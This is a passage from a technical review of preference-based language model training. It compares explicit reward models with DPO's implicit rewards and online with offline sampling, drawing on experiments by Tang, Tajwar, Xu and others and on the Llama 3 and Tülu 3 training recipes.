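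| UltraFeedback | Token-level shift | 66.5 | 60.2 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| UltraFeedback | Domain shift | 62.1 | 72.0 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| RewardMATH | Same distribution | 97.1 | 97.2 | 1.60 | 1.38 |
| RewardMATH | Token-level shift | 98.8 | 51.5 | 1.67 | 1.04 |
| RewardMATH | Domain shift | 50.5 | 51.7 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

When the wording changes, the explicit models are more accurate, by 6.3 points after training on chat and by 47.3 after training on maths. When the subject changes, the implicit models do as well or better. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reflects a common view when it treats weak generalization under distribution shift as a general drawback of doing without an explicit reward model. The new results support that view only for changes of wording.

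The explicit models also did better on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. Razin and colleagues explain that these pairs resemble a token-level shift, because they cover the same kinds of question as the training pairs in different words. The explicit model was more accurate in all 18 comparisons (six models, three runs each) on both the original and the paraphrased answers.

The implicit models' advantage under domain shift is less general than the averages suggest. This table splits the domain-shift results by test set.

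| Training data | Test data | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench maths | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 |
| RewardMATH | UltraFeedback, average of four versions | 48.1 | 46.1 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench code | 60.4 | 74.0 |

All of the advantage comes from RewardBench's maths and code questions. Explicit and implicit models tie on RewardMATH, and after training on maths both rank chat answers slightly worse than chance. The implicit models scored 73.7% on RewardBench maths after training on chat but only 51.5% after training on maths, which is particularly hard to explain. They may have learned cues from the wording of RewardMATH's solutions that don't hold in RewardBench's.

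The theory explains the results for new wording better than the results for new subjects. A new subject brings new words, so implicit models' dependence on tokens should hurt them there too. Razin and colleagues argue only that explicit models should have no special advantage under domain shift, because similar representations help less when the meaning also changes. They leave the question of why implicit models sometimes do better to future work.

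They did rule out two other explanations for the implicit models' weakness. The implicit reward depends on representations of the unfinished answer, which may be misleading, so they trained an explicit model on the average representation of all the answer's tokens. The implicit reward also subtracts the reference model's log-probability, so they trained an implicit model without that term. On Llama 3.1 8B, the first variant behaved much like the standard explicit model, and the second much like the standard implicit model.

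A variant of the explicit model also supports the argument about tokens. The language model receives a question, an answer and a prompt asking whether the answer is correct, and the probability it assigns to "Yes" is the score. This model still predicts tokens, but its score depends on the representation of the whole answer, not on the probability of each word in it. After training on UltraFeedback, it scored 71.4% on the same distribution, 66.6% under token-level shift and 61.6% under domain shift. These figures are close to the explicit model's and show the same pattern.

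The explicit models' margins are 11 to 61% larger than the implicit models' in every row. This matters for training a policy with reinforcement learning, because the earlier work on reward variance found that a policy learns faster when rewards differ more between answers. The evidence is indirect, because that theory concerns answers that the policy writes, but the test pairs come from existing datasets.

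### Comparing the two studies

The unfamiliar datasets that Lin and colleagues used mix both kinds of shift, because the prompts, answers and judges all change at once. However, most of them contain chat, and the summaries are also ordinary prose, so the datasets probably differ mainly in wording and style, with little change as large as that from chat to maths or code. If so, the explicit models' consistent lead agrees with the token-level results of Razin and colleagues.

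The two studies found different gaps between explicit and implicit models on data like their training data. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the explicit model was 10.6 points more accurate in Razin and colleagues' experiment, but only 1.7 points more accurate on average in Lin and colleagues'. The amount of training data is a likely reason. Razin and colleagues trained on 2,000 pairs for five passes, until both kinds of model ranked over 99% of the training pairs correctly, while Lin and colleagues trained on about 100,000 pairs for one or two passes. With more data, each word appears in many good and bad answers, so a model gains less from treating the word as a sign of quality. Average accuracy was 14 points higher in the larger study for implicit models and only 5 points higher for explicit models, although the starting models also differed.

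There is also a theoretical reason to expect implicit rewards to need more data. In the task that Shi and colleagues constructed, the reward depends on $k$ of $d$ possible features. With $n$ comparisons, DPO's estimation error is at least of order $d/n$, while an explicit reward model can reach an error of order $k\log d/n$. With 10 relevant features out of 10,000, $k\log d/n$ is about a hundred times smaller than $d/n$, ignoring constants. Razin and colleagues object that this result relies on an unusual form of reward model and an estimation method designed for that reward. The result therefore shows that such a difference is possible but doesn't establish that ordinary reward models have it.

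The amount of data might also explain conflicting results on maths and code. Lin and colleagues tested Gemma 2B on RewardBench's reasoning category, which covers both subjects.

| Training dataset | Pairs in the dataset | Explicit accuracy on reasoning | Implicit accuracy on reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 22,000 | 62.0 | 73.6 |
| HH-RLHF | 115,000 | 70.3 | 65.0 |
| UltraFeedback | about 100,000 used | 83.0 | 71.7 |

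After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit model led by 11.2 points, yet Razin and colleagues found the implicit models well ahead on maths and code after training on 2,000 pairs from the same dataset. The implicit model's only lead in the table above comes from the smallest dataset. Implicit rewards may carry over better to subjects far from the training data when data are scarce, with explicit models overtaking them as the amount of data grows. But the three datasets also differ in their prompts and judges, and Gemma 2B is only one model. Training both kinds of model on increasingly large subsets of UltraFeedback would test this explanation.

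*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models generalize across different preferences, includes the implicit reward of the Tülu 3 8B DPO model. The implicit reward averaged 55.4, compared with 61.9 to 70.0 for four explicit reward models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. On reasoning questions, it scored 54.1 and the explicit models scored 61.2 to 65.9. The Tülu model had plentiful preference data, which fits the reading above, but the explicit models were trained on different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of using an implicit rather than an explicit reward.

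### From reward accuracy to the DPO–PPO gap

A reward model gets its information from the preference data, so adding one can lose information but can't create any. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that, with exact optimization, RLHF and DPO produce the same policy if the explicit reward model can represent exactly the set of scores that a policy can express as sums of token log-probabilities. With a reference model, the proof also requires that the policy network can represent the optimum. The result holds whatever the amount or coverage of the data, whereas the ideal case in Shi and colleagues' work needed unlimited data. The theorem suggests that the form of the reward could matter a great deal, so if the two methods still differ on the same data, one possible explanation is that ordinary explicit reward models are not restricted to sums over tokens.

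*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* argues that the two-step method has an advantage because judging a response can be easier than writing one. On such tasks, a reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from the preference data. Reinforcement learning then only searches policies that are best under simple rules, a much smaller set than all the policies DPO could reach.

This is compatible with the Hamiltonian-cycle result because the two concern different quantities. Razin and colleagues show that the difficulty of writing answers doesn't make an implicit reward model worse at ranking them, but they accept that it may make a DPO-trained policy worse at writing them. In their experiment, a policy whose implicit reward was 99.3% accurate wrote no valid cycles, so the accuracy of the implicit reward is a poor measure of how well the policy writes answers. PPO would probably have failed too, because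 a starting policy that almost never writes a valid cycle produces almost nothing for the reward model to reward.

Ordinary DPO's dependence on wording matters most when the policy's own answers differ from those in the dataset. If a policy writes "In my view, the answer is yes" after the Persona training, its inability to judge paraphrases does no harm. But when the dataset's answers come from other models, DPO can raise the probability of those models' phrasing and fail to raise, or sometimes even lower, the probability of the policy's own equally good phrasing. An explicit reward model in PPO scores the policy's own answers, and the token-level results suggest that it should judge unfamiliar phrasing more reliably.

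The best available estimate of how much the reward's form affects a trained policy is the 2.7-point difference between explicit and implicit labels in iterative DPO. This is close to PPO's 3.4-point average lead on AlpacaEval 2 in Ivison and colleagues' experiment, but that may be a coincidence, since the policies differ in size and family. In the iterative DPO test, the implicit reward also labeled new answers, which doesn't happen in ordinary DPO, so the test measures the effect of the reward's form only when both methods already train on the policy's own samples.

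## Experiments that isolate fresh sampling from the policy

Researchers can separate the effect of fresh samples from the other differences between DPO and PPO by keeping the loss the same and changing only where the answers come from. They call training on the policy's own new answers online, and training on a fixed dataset offline.

Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported the most detailed experiment of this kind in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). They found that online training beat offline training with the same loss, then tested five possible explanations for the gap.

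### Same loss, different answers

The loss was IPO, the DPO variant with a squared error. Let $\Delta$ be the change in log-probability of the better answer, relative to the SFT model, minus the same change for the worse answer:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_l\mid x)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\beta\Delta-\tfrac12\big)^2\Big]$$

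IPO's loss on a pair is zero when $\Delta = 1/(2\beta)$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the experiment, this is 5, so the target is to multiply the odds of the better answer over the worse by $e^5$, or about 148. DPO's loss has no such target. (The paper's main text gives the target as $\beta/2$, but its appendix has the form above, which fits the statement that a larger $\beta$ means stronger regularization.) Tang and colleagues chose IPO over PPO because IPO works equally well on fixed and new answers, whereas PPO is designed for new ones.

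They judged the policies with the method of Gao and colleagues, which uses a large model in place of human judges. For each of four public datasets (OpenAI's summarization comparisons, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and Chatbot Arena), they trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model on the human labels, then used it to relabel all the training pairs.

Offline training applied the IPO loss directly to these relabelled pairs. Online training first fitted a 770-million-parameter "proxy" preference model to the same pairs. The policy, also with 770 million parameters, then generated two answers to each prompt, and the proxy labelled which was better. All the models came from Google's older T5 family. The score was the share of 2,048 prompts on which the golden model preferred the policy's answer to that of a fixed baseline, a policy trained online against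 the golden model.

Policies improve at first and then overoptimize as they move away from the SFT model, so Tang and colleagues compared online and offline training at equal KL divergence from that model. Online training did better on all four datasets, both at a given divergence and at peak performance. The difference in peaks was larger on summarization and helpfulness than on Chatbot Arena and harmlessness. The paper shows these results as curves without a table of win rates, so the direction of the gap is clearer than its size.

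Several design choices favoured offline training, which makes the advantage of online training more convincing. Offline training used labels from the golden model, which also judged the results, while online training used labels from a smaller proxy that makes mistakes. Tang and colleagues tried many combinations of learning rate, $\beta$ and training length offline but only one online, though earlier work had tuned it for summarization. They had also fine-tuned the SFT model on both answers of every pair, so the offline data resembled what the policy would write. Public datasets often contain answers from other models, so the gap between online and offline training could be wider there.

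### The same answers in a different order

Online training might outperform offline training because a changing policy generates more varied answers than a fixed dataset contains. To test this explanation, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from the online run, along with the proxy's label, and trained a new policy from the same starting model on those pairs in their original order. Because the data and updates were also the same, this should reproduce the online run, and the training statistics did match to about 0.1%.

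They then shuffled the saved pairs and trained a new policy offline on them. The new policy saw the same answers and labels as the online policy, in a different order. On most of the datasets it did little better than a policy trained offline on the original pairs, so variety alone doesn't explain the online advantage. The exception was Chatbot Arena, where training on the shuffled pairs came much closer to the online result.

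Order matters because the policy that trains on a pair should be similar to the policy that generated it. In the online run, each pair compares two answers that the policy is likely to give at that point in training. In the shuffled run, an early update may compare two answers that only a later policy would give, and a late update may correct behavior that the policy no longer shows. The match need not be exact, since performance held steady when Tang and colleagues shuffled the pairs slightly and fell only when they shuffled them enough.

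The shuffled run lost most of the online run's advantage, even though its labels came from the same explicit preference model. So on these datasets, labels from an explicit model weren't enough to keep that advantage without answers that matched the policy.

### Better answers and closer answers

Offline training might also do worse because the dataset's answers are poor. To test this, Tang and colleagues used the final policies from the online runs, which had high win rates, to generate both answers to every prompt, and labelled the pairs with the golden model. A policy trained offline on this data improved only slightly on the SFT model.

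They later built two more datasets using the online policy, one after 800 training steps and one at the end, after 4,000. The table compares all four datasets. The original pairs count as SFT answers because the SFT model had learned to imitate them.

| Who wrote the two answers | Answers close to the starting policy | Contrast between the answers | Result of offline training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset (similar to SFT and SFT) | Both | Small | Hard to beat |
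| SFT model and 800-step policy | One | Large | About as good as the original; the better of the two depends on the dataset |
| 800-step and 4,000-step policies | Neither | Large | Worse than with one SFT answer |
| 4,000-step policy, twice | Neither | Small | Slightly better than the SFT model |

Including at least one answer from the SFT model helped more than raising the quality of the answers or widening the gap between them. This is likely because the policy being trained can learn from a label only about qualities on which the two answers differ. If the online policy gives complete answers and the SFT model gives incomplete ones, the policy being trained can learn about completeness from a pair with one answer of each kind, but not from two complete answers. Training on the mixed pair also lowers the probability of something that policy currently writes.

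Melikidze and colleagues, by contrast, raised DPO's gains with wide-gap pairs written entirely by other models. Their 8-billion-parameter policy was about ten times larger, which may have helped it learn from unfamiliar answers. They also drew each pair's answers from a pool that included weak models, so some of the rejected answers may have shared the SFT model's faults. It therefore helps if offline data is close to the starting policy, but this is not strictly required.

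Tang and colleagues regard the failure of the high-quality dataset as a case that existing theory can't explain. In theory, IPO's optimal policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[p(y\succ\mu)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}})$$

where $\mu$ is the policy that wrote the dataset and $p(y\succ\mu)$ is the chance that answer $y$ beats one of $\mu$'s answers. They read this as a promise that the trained policy will improve on $\mu$, and suggest that the promise fails because the theory assumes $\mu$ could write any possible answer, whereas a well-trained policy writes a narrow range.

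The narrow range probably does matter, but the formula promises less than that. The policy $\mu$ wins half of its comparisons against itself, so it reaches a value of $\tfrac12 - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}})$. The optimal policy $\pi^*$ must do at least as well, which guarantees it a win rate against $\mu$ of only

$$\tfrac12-\beta\big[\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}})-\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}})\big]$$

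If $\mu$ has a divergence of 10 from the SFT model and $\pi^*$ has a divergence of 6, the guarantee at $\beta=0.1$ is a win rate of at least 10% against $\mu$. The objective penalizes divergence from the SFT model, not from $\mu$, so even perfect offline training could produce a policy that usually loses to the one that generated its data.

### Ranking answers and writing them

A third explanation is that an explicit preference model judges answers more accurately than a policy does, and so gives online training better information. Tang and colleagues found that the first part is true. Their proxy preference models ranked 70 to 90% of their training pairs correctly, while the offline policies, used as implicit reward models, reached at most about 70%. The proxy models were also more accurate on new answers written by the online policy, although their accuracy fell as the policy moved away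 from the original data.

However, the offline policies' accuracy on the preference pairs correlated little with their win rates. The online policies wrote the best answers even though they ranked slightly fewer than half of the original pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing. As with the policy that could recognize Hamiltonian cycles but not produce them, accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is weak evidence of what a policy will write.

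Offline training seems to improve the policy indirectly. In all the runs, the better answers in the dataset became less likely during training, and the drop was steepest offline. In this effect, called likelihood displacement, the lost probability goes to answers that no one has judged. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, saw the same drop when they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO, but the better answers became more likely when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback. They attribute the difference to the larger model and to UltraFeedback's pairs, whose answers come from models of different ability and are easier to tell apart.

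None of the policies that Tang and colleagues trained, online or offline, could rank its own answers significantly better than chance. An ideal IPO policy would rank them correctly, because it would have changed each answer's probability in line with its quality. Both kinds of training therefore stopped far from the optimum they share in theory, where the choice of samples could still have a large effect on the result.

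### A loss without rejected answers, and larger policies

The gap between online and offline training might also come from contrastive losses such as IPO and DPO, which lower the probability of the rejected answer. Tang and colleagues tested this with best-of-2, a loss that only trains the policy to imitate the better of two answers. Online training still beat offline training, except on Chatbot Arena, where offline training did as well or slightly better.

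But under best-of-2, the policy trained on the shuffled saved online pairs matched the online policy, whereas under IPO it had fallen behind. Imitating a good answer is useful whenever it appears in training, even if the policy isn't yet likely to write it, but lowering the probability of a bad answer is useful mainly while the policy still writes it. The value of fresh samples therefore depends on the loss, so the effects of the samples and the update rule can't simply be added together.

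Finally, larger policies might learn equally well from either kind of data, so Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters and the same proxy preference model. On two of three tasks, offline training on the shuffled online pairs came much closer to online training as the policy grew. Offline training on the original pairs also narrowed the gap, but more slowly, and they couldn't tell whether it would close or level off. The results on Chatbot Arena were less clear.

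This trend suggests that the 770-million-parameter results overstate how much exact ordering matters for modern models. But the size test has its own bias, because the largest policy was about 14 times the size of the preference model it trained against, which limits what online training can achieve. A larger preference model would probably have widened the gap again.

### What the Google DeepMind experiment leaves open

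Tang and colleagues did not run PPO. Their result is for online and offline IPO, and they only expect it to hold beyond IPO. It can't show whether PPO's clipping, value model or use of reward magnitudes adds anything once the samples are fresh.

Their preference model also differs from the reward model in PPO because it reads both answers together and picks the better one. It doesn't have to score each answer separately or satisfy the Bradley–Terry model, so its labels could be more accurate than those of an ordinary reward model of the same size. They suggest repeating the accuracy comparison with a model that scores one answer at a time.

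They also used only prompts from the training sets, so the experiment doesn't test how well the policies handle new questions.

### When fresh samples help most

Tajwar and colleagues found that whether fresh samples matter depends on how far the best answers are from what the starting policy writes. They varied the age of the samples by having the policy write a batch of 64 to 256 answers, then train on them 64 at a time before writing more. With a batch of 64, every update used answers from the current policy. With 256, the last of four updates used answers from a policy three updates old.

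One set of experiments used reward models trained on preference data that followed artificial rules, so the true quality of every answer was known. In one task, shorter answers were better, but the starting policy rarely produced them. In another, the best answers had the average length in the dataset, which the starting policy already favoured. In the first task, PPO learned faster and produced shorter answers when its samples were fresher. In the second, the age of the samples made almost no difference.

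In a harder version of the short-answer task, they cut 95% of the dataset's responses to short random lengths, so the reward model learned mostly from text unlike the policy's own. Fresh samples helped even more in this version. Two other methods, REINFORCE (a simpler reinforcement-learning algorithm) and reward-weighted regression (supervised fine-tuning that gives high-reward answers more weight), followed the same pattern, though some runs were unstable. Both also did better with fresher samples on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of ordinary instructions.

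Fresh samples help more when the best policy is far from the SFT model. Suppose the SFT model gives the best kind of answer once in 1,000 attempts. A fixed set of 10,000 of its answers contains about 10 of that kind. If training raises the rate to one in ten, the next 10,000 fresh answers contain about 1,000, and the reward model can then distinguish the better ones from the worse. If the SFT model already gives such answers half the time, the fixed set contains about 5,000 and fresh samples add little.

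Tajwar and colleagues expect most real preference training to resemble the first case, because judges tend to prefer longer answers than the SFT model writes. If they are right, the DPO–PPO gap should be largest for weak starting models and for tasks that require a large change in behaviour.

### Why samples without new labels can help

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* investigates why fresh answers help when their labels come from a reward model trained on the original pairs. It compares offline and online DPO using Pythia models that summarize Reddit posts. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model picked the best and worst as a training pair. The reward model started from the same checkpoint as the offline DPO policy and was trained on the same data.

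With GPT-4o judging the summaries, online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's. The gap stayed about the same when the researchers trained on smaller fractions of the preference data. Both methods took the same number of gradient steps, so longer training doesn't explain the gap. A round of online DPO after offline DPO also did better than a second pass of offline DPO over the original pairs.

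Two further tests narrow down the cause. In the first, the researchers added prompts from the SFT dataset, which nearly tripled the online training data but barely changed the win rate. This agrees with the low ranking of prompts in Ivison and colleagues' experiment. In the second, the researchers replaced the preference data with pairs written entirely by the SFT model and labelled by GPT-4o, and online DPO from the SFT model did only about as well as offline DPO.

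That result fits what Tang and colleagues found about closeness to the starting policy. When the offline pairs already come from the starting policy, sampling from it again adds nothing. New samples helped again when online DPO started from the offline DPO policy, which had moved away from the SFT model and so needed samples of its own. The labels in this test may favour offline DPO, because GPT-4o both supplied them and judged the results.

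The 10 to 12 points probably overstate the effect of fresh sampling. The best and worst of 25 summaries usually differ more in quality than the two summaries in a human-labelled pair, and a wider gap alone helps DPO. Tang and colleagues avoided this problem by having the policy write only two answers.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* argues that online training outperforms offline training because judging is easier than writing. If so, online training should lose its advantage on tasks where judging is no easier, and the researchers tried two such tasks. When summaries were limited to two words, online DPO improved on offline DPO by only about 1 point. When quality was measured by ROUGE-L, which counts how many words of a human reference summary appear in the same order, online DPO brought no improvement.

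The results match the prediction but also fit simpler explanations. There are few sensible two-word summaries of a post, so a fixed dataset can cover most of them, and fresh samples should add little for that reason alone. ROUGE-L depends on the wording of a particular reference summary, which a reward model can hardly infer from the post, so online training against that reward model should fail regardless of why online training usually works. A better test would vary the difficulty of judging while keeping answer length and reward model accuracy fixed.

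### Evidence on the update rule

Online DPO and PPO both train on scored fresh answers, so any difference between them must come mainly from how they turn the scores into updates. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) classifies losses by how much information about the reward each one requires. PPO requires a score for each answer, some losses require only the difference between two scores, and DPO requires only which answer is better.

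Online DPO uses only which of two answers the reward model scored higher, while PPO also uses the size of the gap. If the reward model scores two answers 5.0 and 0.0, online DPO makes the same update as if it had scored them 0.51 and 0.50. PPO would change the policy much more in the first case. Using the size of the gap might help PPO when scores are reliable and hurt it when they aren't, since a small gap may be mostly error and a large one may reflect a reward model mistake that the policy can exploit.

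Tajwar and colleagues tested online DPO against PPO on their artificial length tasks. On the two short-answer tasks, online DPO learned faster and reached a better result than PPO, offline DPO and online supervised methods. All the methods performed similarly when average-length answers were best. They suggest that comparing two answers directly gives a stronger and less noisy signal than reinforcement learning, but caution that online DPO won't always beat PPO. The true reward in these tasks depended only on length, which is much simpler than human preferences.

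They also found that using each batch of answers for eight updates instead of one didn't hurt PPO. Online best-of-N, which has no clipping, improved with two updates per batch but got worse with more. This is evidence that clipping lets PPO get more out of each answer, which saves compute because generating answers is slow. This benefit doesn't by itself explain why PPO would end up with a better policy than online DPO when compute isn't the constraint.

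*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared PPO with iterative DPO, in which a reward model labels the new answers. On HH-RLHF with Llama 2 7B, a separate reward model gave the SFT model an average score of 0.532, DPO 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718, so iterative DPO closed 63% of the gap between DPO and PPO. GPT-4 preferred PPO to DPO by 42% to 30% and PPO to iterative DPO by 36% to 28%, with the rest ties, so PPO's lead was only a third smaller over iterative DPO. On programming problems, where test cases supplied the labels, iterative DPO scored below the SFT model at all three model sizes. With 34 billion parameters, it solved 34.2% of introductory problems within five attempts, compared with 38.6% for the SFT model and 44.4% for PPO. But PPO needed careful settings to reach that score. With a batch size of 64 and none of the adjustments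 that follow, it solved only 18.0%. Normalizing the advantages raised this to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy to 44.4%. On HH-RLHF, the same three changes raised PPO's score by only 0.012.

The programming results are weaker evidence for PPO's update rule than they look, because iterative DPO's samples weren't entirely fresh. When none of the model's five attempts at a problem was correct, Xu and colleagues used a solution from the dataset as the preferred answer, whereas PPO trained only on its own programs. On hard problems, iterative DPO was therefore partly learning from text that the policy was unlikely to write, which is the condition that hurt offline training in Tang and colleagues' experiment.

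The value model is unlikely to explain much of PPO's lead over DPO, since GRPO doesn't use one and matched PPO in Hou and colleagues' experiment.

### The share of the gap that fresh samples explain

Online training beat offline training under IPO, best-of-2 and DPO, so fresh samples are enough to produce a gap in the same direction as PPO's lead. It is harder to measure how much of that lead they explain. The best estimate comes from Xu and colleagues' dialogue results, in which iterative DPO closed between a third and two-thirds of the gap to PPO, depending on the judge. Both figures are rough because they come from one dataset and one starting model. Iterative DPO also refreshed its samples only between rounds, so continuous sampling might have closed more of the gap.

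This share of the gain comes from combining fresh samples with an explicit reward model. Tang and colleagues found that shuffled pairs labelled by an explicit reward model did little better than the original pairs. Lin and colleagues found that iterative DPO gained little from new answers when the implicit reward labelled them. Each ingredient had a small effect without the other, so dividing the credit between them would be arbitrary.

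The update rule accounts for at most the remaining third to two-thirds, which also includes differences in tuning and in how often each method refreshed its samples. For dialogue, it isn't even clear which update rule is better. PPO beat iterative DPO in Xu and colleagues' experiment, but online DPO beat PPO on Tajwar and colleagues' length tasks. PPO's advantage is clearer in programming, where rewards are reliable and correct answers are rare, but even there, changing PPO's settings affected its score more than switching from iterative DPO to PPO did.

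If the same proportions applied to the 0.7-point lead that Ivison and colleagues measured, fresh samples with an explicit reward model would account for about 0.2 to 0.4 points, and the update rule for at most 0.3 to 0.5. Neither amount exceeds the half-point difference between their two scores for the same PPO set-up, so their experiment could not have separated the two effects even if it had included online DPO.

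## What published training recipes show

Some developers of full-scale models publish their training recipes, but these reports are weaker evidence than controlled experiments. A developer may pick DPO because it needs less compute, or keep a reward model because the code for it already exists. Unless a report includes an ablation, a run with one component removed or replaced, it can't show what any component contributed. Many developers also disclose little. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) noted in *Tülu 3* that, as of November 2024, the post-training data was not public for any of the top 50 models on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard.

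Three other reports describe their preference training in some detail: *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) from Meta, *Olmo 3* (2025) from the Allen Institute for AI, which also made Tülu 3, and *Ministral 3* (2026) from Mistral. The table compares the four recipes. "Checkable rewards" come from a program that verifies the answer.

| Model | Source of preference pairs | Use of a learned reward model | Order of training |
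|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Human annotators compare answers from two models | Picks the best of 10 to 30 answers for supervised fine-tuning | Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, for six rounds |
| Tülu 3 | GPT-4o rates answers from a pool of models | Supplies the starting point for PPO's value model | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, PPO with checkable rewards |
| Olmo 3 Think | Answers from a strong model paired with answers from a weak one | None, but a general-purpose language model scores chat answers | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning with mostly checkable rewards |
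| Ministral 3 (reasoning) | The policy's own answers | Scores those answers | Reinforcement learning, then online DPO |

### Llama 3 and the reward model without PPO

*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta trained a reward model on human preferences and used it for rejection sampling, which means fine-tuning the model on the highest-scoring of several answers it generated to each prompt. Meta also ran PPO after this step for later versions of Llama 2. For Llama 3, it kept the reward model and rejection sampling but replaced PPO with DPO.

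Llama 3 relied on a reward model even though it was trained with DPO. Before DPO, the reward model chose many of the answers that Llama 3 learned to imitate, and it helped filter out low-quality data. Meta trained the reward model on preference data from every round but used mainly the latest batches for DPO. The answers in those batches came from the best models of the previous rounds, so they were closer to what the policy would write than answers from earlier batches or a public dataset. Annotators rated the strength of each preference on a four-level scale, and Meta discarded pairs from the two weakest levels, which fits the evidence that models learn more from DPO when the two answers differ widely in quality.

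Meta also tried PPO but reported that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on instruction-following tests such as IFEval. The report gives no scores and doesn't describe how Meta tuned PPO, so the size of the advantage is unknown. The direction of the IFEval result agrees with Ivison and colleagues, who found that PPO did worse than DPO where a program checks the answers. Meta had also adapted DPO by leaving formatting tokens out of the loss and adding a term that directly raises the probability of the preferred answer, to counteract likelihood displacement.

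### Tülu 3's comparison of PPO and DPO

Lambert and colleagues published far more of their comparisons. In one, they trained an early Tülu 3 model on UltraFeedback with each of four algorithms and averaged each model's scores across their benchmarks. The starting model averaged 55.7.

| Algorithm | Settings tried | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 | 52.9 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 | 55.2 |
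| PPO | 2 | 54.5 | 55.5 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 6 | 46.8 | 57.3 |

The better PPO run beat ordinary DPO by 0.3 points, but neither improved on the starting model. DPO on the same dataset had raised Tülu 2 by 4.2 points. The two studies used different benchmarks, but the results suggest that a dataset can improve a stronger starting model much less.

Length-normalized DPO divides each answer's log-probability ratio by the number of tokens in the answer:

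$$\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The implicit reward then depends on the average change per token, so long answers no longer have an advantage. With $\beta = 5$, the value in the best run, the effective coefficient is 0.05 for a 100-token answer and 0.01 for a 500-token answer.

This method scored highest, but it also had the most attempts, and its results depended heavily on the settings. Training for one pass over the data instead of three, with the same $\beta$ and learning rate, raised the average from 53.4 to 57.3. That 3.9-point gain is about 13 times the difference between the better PPO run and ordinary DPO.

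Later in Tülu 3's development, the team compared PPO and DPO again, using one of their own preference mixtures and the same prompts for both. PPO's average score was slightly lower, but they had trained the reward model only once and hadn't tuned it. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO about 4 hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as much machine time. Lambert and colleagues wrote that more tuning might well have improved PPO, and that they chose DPO because it was more economical. Tülu 3's use of DPO is therefore not evidence that DPO trains better models.

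### Tülu 3's preference data

The team put most of its effort into the data. Its pipeline takes answers to each prompt from four randomly chosen models, and GPT-4o rates each from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The highest-rated answer becomes the preferred answer, and a random lower-rated answer becomes the rejected one. Replacing GPT-4o with any of four other judges changed the average score by at most 0.7 points.

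Replacing the whole dataset mattered more, with the final mixture beating UltraFeedback by 1.8 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 3.3 points for the 70-billion-parameter one. Adding pairs for new prompts also improved the results, but increasing the number of pairs built from the same UltraFeedback prompts from 64,000 to 383,000 did not. Preference pairs written specifically for maths and coding did not improve scores on those subjects.

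Lambert and colleagues also tested pairs in which the SFT model wrote one of the two answers. Including such pairs gave a higher average than a dataset written entirely by other models, which agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that one answer from the starting policy is enough to help. But the set that Lambert's team labelled as policy-generated makes up only 7% of the final 8B mixture, so the recipe relies mainly on other models' answers.

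The learning rate can change which dataset looks better. The team trained the 70B model on two mixtures at several learning rates, two of which were used for both mixtures. At the higher of these two rates, the older mixture led by 1.6 points. At the lower one, the mixture the team finally chose led by 3.2. A study that fixed the learning rate in advance could have ranked either mixture first, depending on the rate.

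In the finished models, preference training brought most of the improvement over the SFT model. The 8B model averaged 60.6 after supervised fine-tuning, 64.7 after DPO and 65.1 after the last stage. AlpacaEval 2 accounts for 43% of the gain from DPO. Part of the maths improvement also looks specific to the benchmark. DPO raised the score on MATH, which the team used during development, by 10.5 points, but the score on the held-out DeepMind Mathematics by only 0.7. The team thinks the main reason is that MATH requires answers in a particular notation, which the models learned to use even where it wasn't wanted.

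### Rewards that a program can check

The last stage of Tülu 3 is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It uses PPO, but a program takes the place of the reward model. For a maths problem, the program extracts the final answer and compares it with the known solution. For an instruction such as "write exactly three paragraphs", it checks the constraint. The reward $v$ replaces $r$ in the KL-penalized objective:

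$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if the answer passes the check}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

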